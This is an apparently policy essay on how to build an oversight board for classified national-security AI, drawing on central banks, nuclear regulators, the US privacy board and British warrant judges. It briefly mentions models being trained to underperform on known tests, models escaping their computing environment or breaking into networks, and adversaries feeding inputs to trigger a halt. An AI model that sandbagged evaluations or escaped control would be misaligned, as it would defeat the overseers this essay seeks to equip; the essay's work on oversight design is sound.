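Financial stability, which many central banks must protect alongside stable prices, resembles AI safety more closely than inflation does. Debelle observed that governments have generally left the goal vague, and defined it partly by what it is not. Everyone agrees that 2008 was instability, but not on what stability is. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a ranked mandate, with stability first and support for government policy second. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the Chancellor praised the committee for letting banks make more large mortgages relative to income, and asked it to "target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability". Although the ranking is clear, stability has no numerical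 target, so an outsider would struggle to show that the committee had compromised it for the sake of the second goal.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power shows what can happen when one body has to both promote a secret technology and check its safety. In 1946 Congress moved the atomic bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and made most information about nuclear weapons and reactors secret by default. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies. The commission then had to encourage the new industry, license its reactors and protect the public from them, while still making weapons.

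The two duties conflicted within two years. A company led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie. In June 1956 the commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little evidence to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit in August anyway, and at first kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the commission to publish such reports. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. A loose metal plate had blocked the coolant, so the accident does not prove that the advisers' particular worries were right, but the commission still handled their report badly.

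In 1965 the commission shelved an updated study of how much harm a severe accident could do. The study's estimates were worse than those the commission had published in 1957, and the commission did not release the papers until 1973. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach a mock reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its assurances about emergency cooling systems.

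Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research, development and weapons. One motive was distrust of the old commission. Another was the White House's desire for a single energy research agency after the 1973 oil embargo. The congressional committee responsible for nuclear energy had itself championed nuclear power, which helps explain why the split took 20 years.

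An AI board told both to speed adoption and to check safety would be in the old commission's position. It could justify any approval as speeding adoption and any refusal as protecting safety, and secrecy would hide the evidence that might show the real reason. The NSA already has a milder form of this conflict because it is both a judge of models and a customer for them. Congress should leave promotion to the agencies that want the systems, since they will do it anyway.

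But separation can make a regulator too cautious, because it gets no credit for a technology's benefits. The nuclear industry has long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of needless delay, and in 2024 Congress ordered the commission to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A ranked mandate could address this problem by giving the board a secondary duty to decide promptly. The board controls how quickly it decides, and it can be prompt without wanting more AI in use.

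### What could replace the inflation rate

There are four available substitutes for an inflation target. Each would have to work when the public cannot see the evidence, developers and agencies want a favourable result, and the technology may change within months.

*Capability thresholds* are the most familiar. A threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Testers with clearances can measure this in secret while the threshold stays public. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have worked this way for decades, combining published limits on encryption strength and chip performance with classified assessment methods. The threshold need not be a measure of computing power. A common one is 10²⁶ operations used in training, but De Mooy calls such figures a screen and not a definition of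 risk. Developers can stay just below the line, and further training can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over.

Tests of what a model can do are harder to evade, but a developer could still train a model to do badly on a known test, or an agency could test it without the tools it will have in the field. Several models working together may also cross a threshold that none of them crosses alone. Thresholds also go out of date quickly. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have a regulator revise its standards on a fixed cycle, but never let the public's margin of safety fall below that of the previous cycle. This would stop the regulator from quietly loosening its standards, but could lock in a mistake. A threshold is also an incomplete target, because it identifies which systems need scrutiny but not whether their safeguards are good enough.

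*A tolerated probability of harm* comes closest to an inflation target in form. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted one in 1986: a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden death in an accident. Such a goal hardly dates, because it describes what society will accept and not how a machine works. The trouble is measuring it. Suppose Congress tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that any one system would cause a catastrophe. If the true chance is p, the probability of n quiet system-years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a clean record to show with 95% confidence that p is below the limit, this must be no more than 0.05 when p is 1 in 10,000, which gives:

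n ≈ 3/p = 30,000

An agency with 40 systems would need 750 years. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model. The board's estimate would rest largely on judgement, and an interested party could change it substantially by adjusting a few assumptions.

*Required evidence* avoids the need for a number. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A law could forbid deployment until the board has examined one. Compliance is easy to check, even in secret, and the rule survives changes in technology because the argument has to fit each new system. But people can write a safety case without examining whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all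 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was riddled with errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework and checking whether that framework was adequate. Nimrod's safety case might have passed the first check, so a board's mandate should require the second.

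*Incident counts* are the easiest of the four to explain to a voter, but also the easiest to game, even though they look objective. A team that monitors its systems poorly will find few incidents, and a team that will suffer for reporting incidents can call them something else. Officials can classify the rest as secret. The definition of an incident also goes out of date, because an event that alarms people one year may be routine the next.

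Incidents are more useful for judging the board if it has to predict them. Each time it examines a system, it could record its estimate of the chance that the system will get past a particular safeguard in the following year's tests. If it gives each of 40 systems a 5% chance, about two breaches should be expected. Eight would be strong evidence that the board underestimates risk, unless the systems share a flaw and fail together. Legislators could check this using only the totals. Central banks already do something similar. The Bank of England published its first Forecast Evaluation Report in January 2026, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Bad forecasts of small failures would be a reason to doubt that the board can foresee a catastrophe, though good ones would not prove that it can.

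The most workable mandate would combine these. Congress would name the harms to prevent, the board would set and publish thresholds for them, and no system would go into use before the board had judged the evidence. The board would be scored continually on its own predictions.

### Two sample clauses

Both clauses below are illustrations, and neither comes from a bill. The first is vague:

> The Board shall promote the safe and responsible adoption of advanced AI by national security agencies, having regard to the public interest and American leadership.

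The second is more precise:

> Before an agency deploys a covered AI system, the Board shall determine whether the system, with its safeguards in place, can leave its assigned computing environment or give an untrained person decisive help in making a biological weapon. The Board shall decide each case within 45 days unless an accurate determination requires more time. It shall publish its capability thresholds and review them every six months. If an agency deploys a system without a determination, or events contradict one, the chair shall explain why to the responsible committees of Congress within 30 days.

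After a year, a member of Congress could use them as follows.

| What the legislator wants to know | Under the vague clause | Under the precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Did the board do its work? | Has it promoted responsible adoption? Almost any record supports a yes. | How many systems did agencies deploy, and how many had a determination first? |
| Was it right? | Nothing in the clause could turn out to be wrong. | Which determinations did events contradict, and what did the board miss? |
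| Was it too slow? | Did it give enough weight to American leadership? | How many cases took longer than 45 days, and why? |
| Has the standard kept up? | There is no standard to update. | When did the board last change a threshold, and did it loosen any? |

The explanation duty is adapted from the Bank of England's open letters, and the British experience shows how hard it is to predict how often a trigger will be met. Financial News reports that in 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough from target to require a letter perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. But the Governor did not have to write one for ten years. Congress would know even less about how often an AI board will err, so it should expect to revise the 45 days, the six months and the list of harms after seeing a few years of results.

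## Choosing the board's powers: report, recommend, approve or stop

Under the precise sample clause, an agency could deploy an AI system without waiting for the board's determination, and the chair could only explain to Congress what had happened. Congress could give the board more power. The weakest power is to report its findings. A board could also recommend changes that officials must publicly accept or reject, withhold approval that officials need in advance, or order a system already in use to stop. American and British bodies have used the first three powers on secret programmes for years.

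### Reporting: the privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a five-member American body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its members can read classified files and publish their conclusions, but they cannot change a programme. Two reports from 2014 are the best test of how much influence those powers give the board.

The earlier one dealt with telephone records. Every day the NSA collected the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. An analyst could search for a number only after one of 22 designated officials had found reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had been in touch with 40 others, and none of the lists overlapped,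 one search would reach more than 65,000 numbers. The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and the board then reviewed it.

PCLOB (2014) concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which officials had relied on, did not authorise the programme. Section 215 let the FBI, but not the NSA, obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The NSA's records had no link to any particular investigation when it collected them, and a whole country's calls could be "relevant" only if the word had no limits. The law also covered only records that companies already held, but the programme required them to supply new ones each day. Two of the five board members disagreed with this legal conclusion.

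The board also examined whether the programme worked. Intelligence officials had said their surveillance programmes helped disrupt dozens of plots. The board had access to the classified evidence and could not find "a single instance" in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

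In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. It also allowed outside lawyers and experts to argue before the secret surveillance court, as the board had proposed. Other pressures also contributed to these changes. A separate review group had already advised President Obama that the government should stop storing the records, a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Section 215 was about to expire. But board members briefed the White House in December 2013 and gave Obama their views in person on 8 January 2014, nine days before he announced that he would end the programme in its existing form.

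The other report covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. In July 2014 PCLOB found the core of this programme lawful and valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism included information from it. The board's members were less comfortable with the unknown number of Americans' messages that the NSA collected incidentally, and with searches of the database for particular Americans. They wrote that these features pushed the programme "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness". According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the board approved its ten recommendations unanimously.

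Eight years later, the board's staff found that the government and Congress had implemented 10 of its 12 recommendations on telephone records and 6 of its 10 on Section 702 by August 2022 (PCLOB, *Recommendations Assessment Report*, 2022). They had partly implemented the rest or were still working on them.

That is a good record for a body with no power to compel anyone, though the total of 16 out of 22 somewhat overstates its influence. The board's own staff made the assessment, and they left out two reports on CIA and NSA activities because the assessments were still classified. Some of the unfinished recommendations also mattered more than those that agencies adopted. The board had asked the NSA to measure how many communications involving people in the United States it was collecting. In 2016 the NSA said it remained committed to finding a way. The next year the director of national intelligence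 told senators that an accurate count was infeasible, and the agencies still held that position in 2022. The board also recommended developing a method for judging whether counterterrorism programmes work. The Intercept (2015) noted that nobody had acted on this after six months, and in 2022 the staff still listed it as in progress.

The board had less success when its members disagreed. Its 2023 review of Section 702 made 19 recommendations, and the majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications. The two Republican members publicly rejected the majority's approach. In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 without a warrant rule but tightened the FBI's procedures. The changes included minimum penalties and other accountability measures for staff who search improperly, according to Kuersten's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America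 Act* (2025). FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The FBI had begun its own reforms before the 2023 review, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the board caused.

In 2014 the NSA was using Section 702 to collect messages that mentioned a target's email address, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. The board regarded this as largely unavoidable and asked only for further study. The NSA stopped in 2017, after its compliance failures led the surveillance court to delay its annual approval, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. The court, which could withhold approval the NSA needed, obtained more than the board had requested.

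### Does an advisory board make bad programmes look respectable?

Some critics think a board without binding power is worse than none because it reassures the public about programmes it cannot change. WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, wrote that the first Section 702 report gave surveillance "a bogus stamp of legitimacy". A board may recommend only modest changes because it hopes officials will accept them. Officials can then adopt the changes and cite the board whenever someone challenges the programme itself.

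The history of Section 702 provides some support for this. The Intercept described most of the 2014 recommendations as tweaks. The 2026 staff report still cited the board's 2014 conclusion that the programme would be a poor tool for repressing domestic dissent, long after officials had found improper FBI searches for protesters.

The best reply is that the same five people had reviewed the telephone records programme six months earlier, and a majority had called it unlawful and recommended ending it. A board's approval is useful evidence only if the board doesn't approve everything. This board had recently condemned a comparable programme, so its approval is some evidence, especially since the government went on to adopt most of its advice.

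Binding law can also fail. From 2018 to 2024, Section 702 required the FBI to get a warrant before viewing Americans' data in certain criminal investigations. Goitein (2026), a surveillance expert at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI never complied. When a rule applies in secret, somebody has to check whether agencies are following it, and a board with access can do that even if it can't punish them.

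This reply holds only if the board remains able to deliver bad news. In 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) criticised the removals while they were still being challenged in court. The staff produced the 2026 report under the one remaining member, a Republican. It praised Section 702 and warned that FBI agents might be searching for Americans too rarely. A civil liberties lawyer quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said it was "not a real PCLOB report". The staff had disclosed that a full board approved the project in 2024 but never voted on the findings, yet the board's name was on the cover. An AI board's statute should forbid anyone from using the board's name for findings that its members have not voted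 on.

### Recommending: the nuclear safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites that make and maintain American nuclear weapons, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The DNFSB cannot order a site to do anything. But when it issues a formal recommendation, the law obliges the Secretary to answer:

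1. The board sends its recommendation to the Secretary. Under the U.S. Code, it then publishes the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public 30 days to comment.
2. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, according to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*. The Secretary publishes this answer, and the U.S. Code gives the public another 30 days to comment on it.
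3. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board can reaffirm its recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to committees of both houses of Congress, under the U.S. Code (2016).
4. For each part accepted, the Secretary must send the board an implementation plan within 90 days, as the U.S. Code (2023) provides.
5. The department has a year to carry out the plan. If it needs longer, it must explain the delay to Congress.

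The published documents omit classified information. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public safety, the recommendation also goes to the president, who decides instead of the Secretary.

Recommendation 1991-1, on the department's nuclear safety standards, shows the procedure working as Congress intended. According to the DNFSB timeline, the board delivered it on 8 March 1991 and published it five days later. The department responded on 13 May, the due date. Its plan arrived on 16 August, one day late, and the board closed the case on 27 October 1992, less than 20 months after delivering the recommendation.

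Some accepted recommendations go less smoothly. Recommendation 2001-1 concerned highly radioactive waste stored in ageing tanks at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department accepted it and wrote a plan, but kept revising the plan. When the fifth revision proposed further delays, the board demanded a report on the risks within 60 days, according to DNFSB's *Board Issues a Reporting Requirement for a Report from DOE*.

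The board has issued about 60 recommendations since 1990, roughly half of them in its first five years. Secretaries have accepted most of them, at least in part. The acceptance rate probably overstates the board's influence, because a Secretary who wants to avoid a public argument can accept a recommendation and then move slowly. The board may also avoid recommendations it expects the Secretary to reject. But when the department moves slowly, Congress can see which planned dates it has missed. The department must also report to Congress each year on its progress with accepted recommendations, although the Department of Energy (2026) report for the year ending September 2025 is dated May 2026.

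The procedure has no good remedy for a department that stops responding. In July 2026 Lee (2026), a member of the board, told Congress that the department had met none of the plan commitments on open recommendations that were due or overdue in the period. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the department had also denied eight of the board's requests for access in six months. In October 2025, The Spokesman-Review had reported that the board was down to one member and would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January unless it gained members. GAO had warned that the board would then be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". The Secretary had always been free to reject a formal recommendation, but without the power to issue one, the board would lose its right to an answer.

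That right would be valuable to an AI board because an agency can now ignore a worrying test result without anyone deciding to ignore it. Under the nuclear procedure, the head of the agency would have to put a refusal in writing and send the reasons to Congress, classified if necessary. Some officials would still refuse, but they would probably read the evidence more carefully first.

### Approving: the British Judicial Commissioners

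In Britain, when a minister decides to let the security service MI5 intercept a suspect's calls, the warrant takes effect only if a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, approves it. Ministers used to decide alone. In 2014 Theresa May, then Home Secretary, personally authorised 2,345 interception and property warrants, or about nine every working day. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced the second approval, which officials call the "double lock".

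Under the Act, commissioners review the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and the intrusion proportionate, rather than deciding the case afresh. They apply the principles that a court uses in judicial review. In its traditional form, judicial review lets a court strike down only a decision that no reasonable minister could have made. When basic rights are involved, judges look harder and ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure would serve it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Critics of the bill feared that commissioners would merely check the paperwork, so Parliament added a duty to consider each case with enough care to protect privacy.

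A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judges, to look at the case again, but cannot overrule him. In an emergency the minister can issue a warrant immediately, and a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

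The Commissioner's annual reports show that the judges refuse a very small fraction of the thousands of applications they consider each year. The refusal rate could be low because the judges are timid or because competent lawyers have learned not to submit weak applications. To tell which, one would need to know how many applications officials withdrew or narrowed after a commissioner questioned them. An AI board should publish those numbers along with its refusals. Auditors could also send the board a few deliberately flawed applications each year and count how many it catches.

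The greater weakness of approval is that it depends on what the applicant discloses. In 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5 had been keeping intercepted data on computer systems without proper controls on copying and deletion. MI5 had known about the problem for a long time while assuring commissioners that it handled the data properly. A tribunal later ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully between 2014 and 2019. The judges had been approving warrants on a false basis, and no standard of review could have corrected that. But MI5 constantly needed new warrants, so once Fulford knew the facts he could demand improvements as a condition of further approvals, whereas an advisory board would have had to persuade MI5 to make them.

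Judges also need technical help, so the Act provides for a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the Commissioner and ministers on how changes in technology affect surveillance and how agencies could use their powers less intrusively. The panel does not vote on warrants, which suits surveillance because the main question there is usually whether a particular intrusion is justified. An AI board would mainly have to judge what the model can do, so its technical specialists would have to be among the people who decide.

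The review standard would need to change for the same reason. Congress could instruct the board to reach its own finding on capabilities and safeguards, but to accept the agency's judgement of military value unless that judgement is plainly unreasonable.

An approval system for AI would also need to define what the board is approving. A warrant covers named targets or a stated purpose and expires after a fixed period, but a developer may alter a model many times a year. If 40 systems each had a monthly update, the board would receive 480 applications a year, or nearly two every working day. The board could instead approve each system within stated limits, such as which tools it may use and which networks it may reach, and require a new application only when a change would exceed those limits. Developers and agencies would then decide which changes required a new application, so the board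 would need to check a sample of those decisions.

### Stopping a system in use

No outside board seems to have had the power to shut down an entire secret military or intelligence system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did order the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987, after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, but that was a civilian plant whose owner needed a public licence. A Dutch law that took effect in 2024 lets the intelligence oversight body order the agencies to end particular operations against foreign cyber threats, though the agencies' ministers can appeal to the highest administrative court. This is a closer precedent, but ending one hacking operation is a much smaller step than withdrawing a model that several agencies rely on.

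Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes a milder version, in which a new authority modelled on the privacy board could recommend that an agency stop using an AI system if the need for it did not meaningfully outweigh the risks to privacy and civil rights. The privacy board itself recommended ending the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, and the collection ended about 22 months later. A delay that long would be far too long if a model had begun breaking into other computers.

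An effective halt power would need a legal trigger, such as evidence that a system had defeated a safeguard. The board would need to know where every copy was running, including copies held by contractors, and agencies would need a tested way to switch the copies off and something to replace them. If a model were defending a hospital network or filtering missile warnings, a sudden halt could be more dangerous than the fault that prompted it. The board should therefore also be able to order partial restrictions, such as cutting off a model's internet access or requiring a person to approve each action.

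A programme can continue after its legal authority ends. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, Masnick and Cushing reported on the technology blog Techdirt. In November the privacy group EPIC wrote that an order of the surveillance court was the only legal document allowing the programme to continue. A halt order for AI would need to state whether agencies could continue under an older permission, and someone would have to check that the machines were off.

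Security agencies have both good and self-interested reasons to resist giving a board the power to halt a system. A commander answers for the people who die if a system goes down during an operation, and the board may know little about that operation. An enemy who learned of a halt would know when to attack, and might even trigger a halt of a defensive system by feeding it inputs that make it misbehave. These are arguments for keeping any halt narrow, short and secret at first. They are less convincing as arguments against giving the board the power at all, because an agency that relies on a model has an incentive to explain away signs that the model is dangerous.

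### Comparing the four powers

The table compares how each power would probably work for classified AI. Legal exposure means the risk that someone goes to court to challenge the board's decision or its right to decide.

| Power | Influence | Legal exposure | Speed | Blame for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Considerable when a leak or an expiring law has already made a programme an issue, weaker otherwise | Low, since a report binds nobody | Months for a full review, but it does not hold up the agency | Mostly for missing a danger |
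| Recommend and require an answer | Good at making officials decide, weaker at making them act | Low, since the agency head remains free to refuse | Weeks for an answer, sometimes years for a remedy | Shared with the official who accepts or refuses |
| Approve | High, if applications are honest | High, since a refusal binds the agency | Delays each deployment unless there is an emergency route | Heavy for approving a system that fails, or refusing one that was needed |
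| Stop | Very high, if the board can verify the halt | Highest, especially during a military operation | Minutes or hours with preparation, much longer without it | Heaviest, since any loss during the halt can look like the board's fault |

In the United States, one legal risk of giving a board the power to approve or stop a military system is a constitutional challenge. Opponents could argue that the decision belongs to the president, and that experts whom the president cannot control have no right to make it. The risk is much lower for a board that only reports or recommends.

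A member who must sign an approval, and can be blamed for it, will probably read the test results more closely than one who contributes to an annual report. But the agency can deflect blame after an accident by saying that the board cleared the system. Secrecy also biases members toward approval, because most of the people who know about a refusal will be officials who wanted the system. Members will therefore hear complaints when they refuse and few when they approve. That pressure may reverse only after a disaster becomes public.

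The board needs different powers for different systems. The duty to answer should cover all of them, because it adds little burden and leaves the choice with an official accountable to the president. Advance approval makes sense for the few systems that approach a danger Congress has named, such as escape from human control. The agency head and the board would both have to agree, with the board ruling only on whether the system crosses the threshold for that danger. For systems in use, the board could impose restrictions for perhaps 72 hours, giving elected officials time to take over the decision.

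The nuclear safety board's experience in 2026 suggests one change to the duty to answer. An Energy Secretary who ignores a deadline suffers no immediate consequence, so silence is easier than a refusal. An AI statute could instead put the AI board's recommended restriction into effect if the agency head has not replied by the deadline. The agency head could lift it at any time by sending Congress a signed refusal with reasons.

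## Setting terms and protecting members from dismissal

If a board refuses to approve an official's system, the official can wait for the board's members to leave or try to replace them. How quickly either works depends on how long members serve, how many terms end together, whether members can serve again, and how many members the board needs to act.

### How many seats one president fills

If a board has n seats and T-year terms, *staggered* so that they end at regular intervals, n/T terms end each year. A president who serves four years therefore fills about 4n/T seats.

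| Board | Seats | Term (years) | Terms ending in four years | Share of the board | Average time since appointment (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 | 2 | 29% | 7 |
| Privacy board | 5 | 6 | 3.3 | 67% | 3 |
| Nuclear safety board | 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that every member serves a full term, so at any moment members have served half their terms on average. The share of seats a president fills in one four-year term is 4/T regardless of the board's size, so adding seats does not reduce it. Terms must be longer than eight years to keep a one-term president from filling half the seats, and longer than sixteen to keep a two-term president from doing so. The Fed's terms meet the first condition but not the second.

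Staggered terms need fixed end dates. When Congress rebuilt the privacy board in 2007, it told the president to give the first five members terms of two, three, four, five and six years, according to CounselStack's *42 U.S.C. Chapter 21E*. One seat therefore expired in five of every six years, and three or four expired in each four-year presidential term. But members who were appointed late served only the rest of the term. The privacy blogger Dissent noted in *Senate confirms PCLOB members ahead of Privacy Shield second-annual review* (2018) that the Senate confirmed Edward Felten, a computer scientist, in October 2018 for a term with about three months left.

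Congress solved that problem in 2022. Under the current statute, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the six years start on the day of appointment, so everyone gets a full term, but members who join together now also leave together. If a president appointed four people in one month, all four terms would end in the same month six years later, and whoever was then in office could replace a majority at once. An AI board should use the fixed calendar and let a person appointed to the last two years of a term serve the next full one as well.

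The limit on party membership does not guarantee that both parties are represented on the privacy board. No more than three of its five members may belong to one party, and a president who appoints somebody from another party must first consult that party's leaders in Congress. But the rule does not require a president to fill the other seats. Three members make a *quorum*, the smallest number with which the board may lawfully act, so three members of the president's party could run it alone. Something close to this has happened at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. Trump fired a Democratic member in 2025, and FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* reports that two Republicans now sit on the board and the third seat is vacant.

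A quorum of four on a five-member board would guarantee that at least one member from outside the president's party took part. It would also let members from outside the party stop all work by staying away, and let the president stop it by leaving two seats empty. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, allows at most three members from one party and needs four for a quorum. It had too few members for a quorum in 2019 and again in 2025.

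The Fed's 14-year terms also protect it less than the table suggests, because few governors serve them out. Fifteen new governors joined during the four presidential terms from January 2009 to January 2025 (five, two, four and four), when the formula predicts eight. Nine of the 15 had left by the end of 2025, after less than five years on average, though that average will rise once the other six are counted. Jeremy Stein went back to Harvard after two years. Adriana Kugler resigned in August 2025, less than six months before her term ended, and Trump gave the seat to Stephen Miran, one of his economic advisers. The privacy board has had the same problem. Adam Klein became chairman in October 2018 for a term that ran to January 2024, and left in 2021.

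If each member has a chance h of leaving early in any year, and successors serve out the unfinished terms, a president can expect to make

4n(1/T + h)

appointments. The Fed's 15 newcomers in 16 years imply that h is about 6%. Now suppose that an AI board has seven members with ten-year terms. With no early departures, a president fills 2.8 seats. At the Fed's rate the figure is 4.5, which is a majority. If 15% of members left each year, which is quite possible when AI companies pay far more than the government, the president would make seven appointments. Long terms are worth little unless the pay and the work persuade people to stay.

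### Independence on paper and in practice

Turnover is also the simplest test of whether formal protection works. Cukierman and colleagues, whose index of central bank laws predicted inflation only in industrial countries, calculated the average number of times a year each country changed its central bank governor between 1950 and 1989. The rates ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where a governor lasted about 13 months. Argentine law set a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. No industrial country's rate exceeded about 0.2, or one change every five years.

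A low turnover rate can mislead, since a central bank governor who always obliges the finance minister may keep the job for decades. High turnover may be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Using data on up to 137 countries, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* that governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high.

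Politicians can also put pressure on central bankers without removing them. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) uses country reports from two commercial forecasting firms to track such pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. About a tenth of the banks came under pressure in an average year, and nearly four in ten did at least once during the period, including some with strong legal independence. These figures are probably too low, because forecasters can report only pressure that somebody has noticed. Politicians almost always wanted looser monetary policy.

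Thomas Drechsel (2024) tried to measure the damage in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*. From archival records, he counted more than 800 personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because most contacts are innocent, Drechsel used a case where historians know the president applied pressure, Nixon's campaign to make the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, loosen policy before the 1972 election. He then used a statistical model to separate that kind of contact from the rest and trace what happened to the economy afterwards. By his estimate, half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by 7 or 8% without raising output. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the result depends heavily on one president, whose term also included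 price controls and the end of the dollar's link to gold.

Nixon pressured Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman, without ever dismissing him, so a stricter removal rule would have made no difference. Members of an AI board would meet agency officials constantly, often in secure rooms closed to reporters. Drechsel could count contacts between presidents and Fed officials only because presidential diaries survive. The board could keep its own record from its first day, listing every contact between a member and the White House, an agency head or a developer, and send Congress the totals.

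### How the privacy board lost its quorum

In January 2025 the privacy board had four members. President Biden had nominated a Republican lawyer, J. Tyler McGaughey, for the fifth seat in June 2024, as MeriTalk's *White House Aims to Bring Privacy Board to Full Roster* reported, but McGaughey never took it up. On 21 January, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed two of the three Democrats, Felten and Travis LeBlanc. They had two days to resign or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Both men, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, refused to resign, and he dismissed them.

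He also dismissed the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose time on the board was due to end days later, according to MeriTalk. That left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member, and the board two short of a quorum. After Franklin's departure, dismissing one more member would have been enough to leave the board without a quorum. Felten had been the only technologist among the four.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep information from Congress. The statute does not mention removal, so the case depended on what Congress had implied. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them and ordered the board to take them back. He reasoned that unrestricted power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence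 oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

On 1 July, six weeks after a court ruled in favour of the dismissed members LeBlanc and Felten, the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges held that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit a president's power of removal. Courts had occasionally inferred a limit that a statute did not state, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does, and the privacy board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten argued that the public would suffer if the board could not function. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about two other agencies and had still kept their dismissed members out.

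In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled for the president in June 2026, as Law360 reported in *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The privacy board's case was still open in mid-November, when James urged the appeals court to protect the board. Days later a panel of the same court heard arguments about removals at two small boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). By then even a complete victory would have restored only one of the two men, because Felten's right to stay had expired in January 2026.

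The board had prepared for losing its quorum. In October 2024 its members adopted PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), which delegates authority for such periods. Williams said in February 2025 that the policy left the board "in a stronger position than ever before" to carry on, because the staff could keep working and publish as long as one member remained. The staff have kept publishing, and some of their work has been critical. The November 2026 version of PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a report which found that the FBI's system for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and has little influence on how the bureau uses its resources. But the board cannot open new projects without a quorum, so the staff are working through an agenda that earlier members set.

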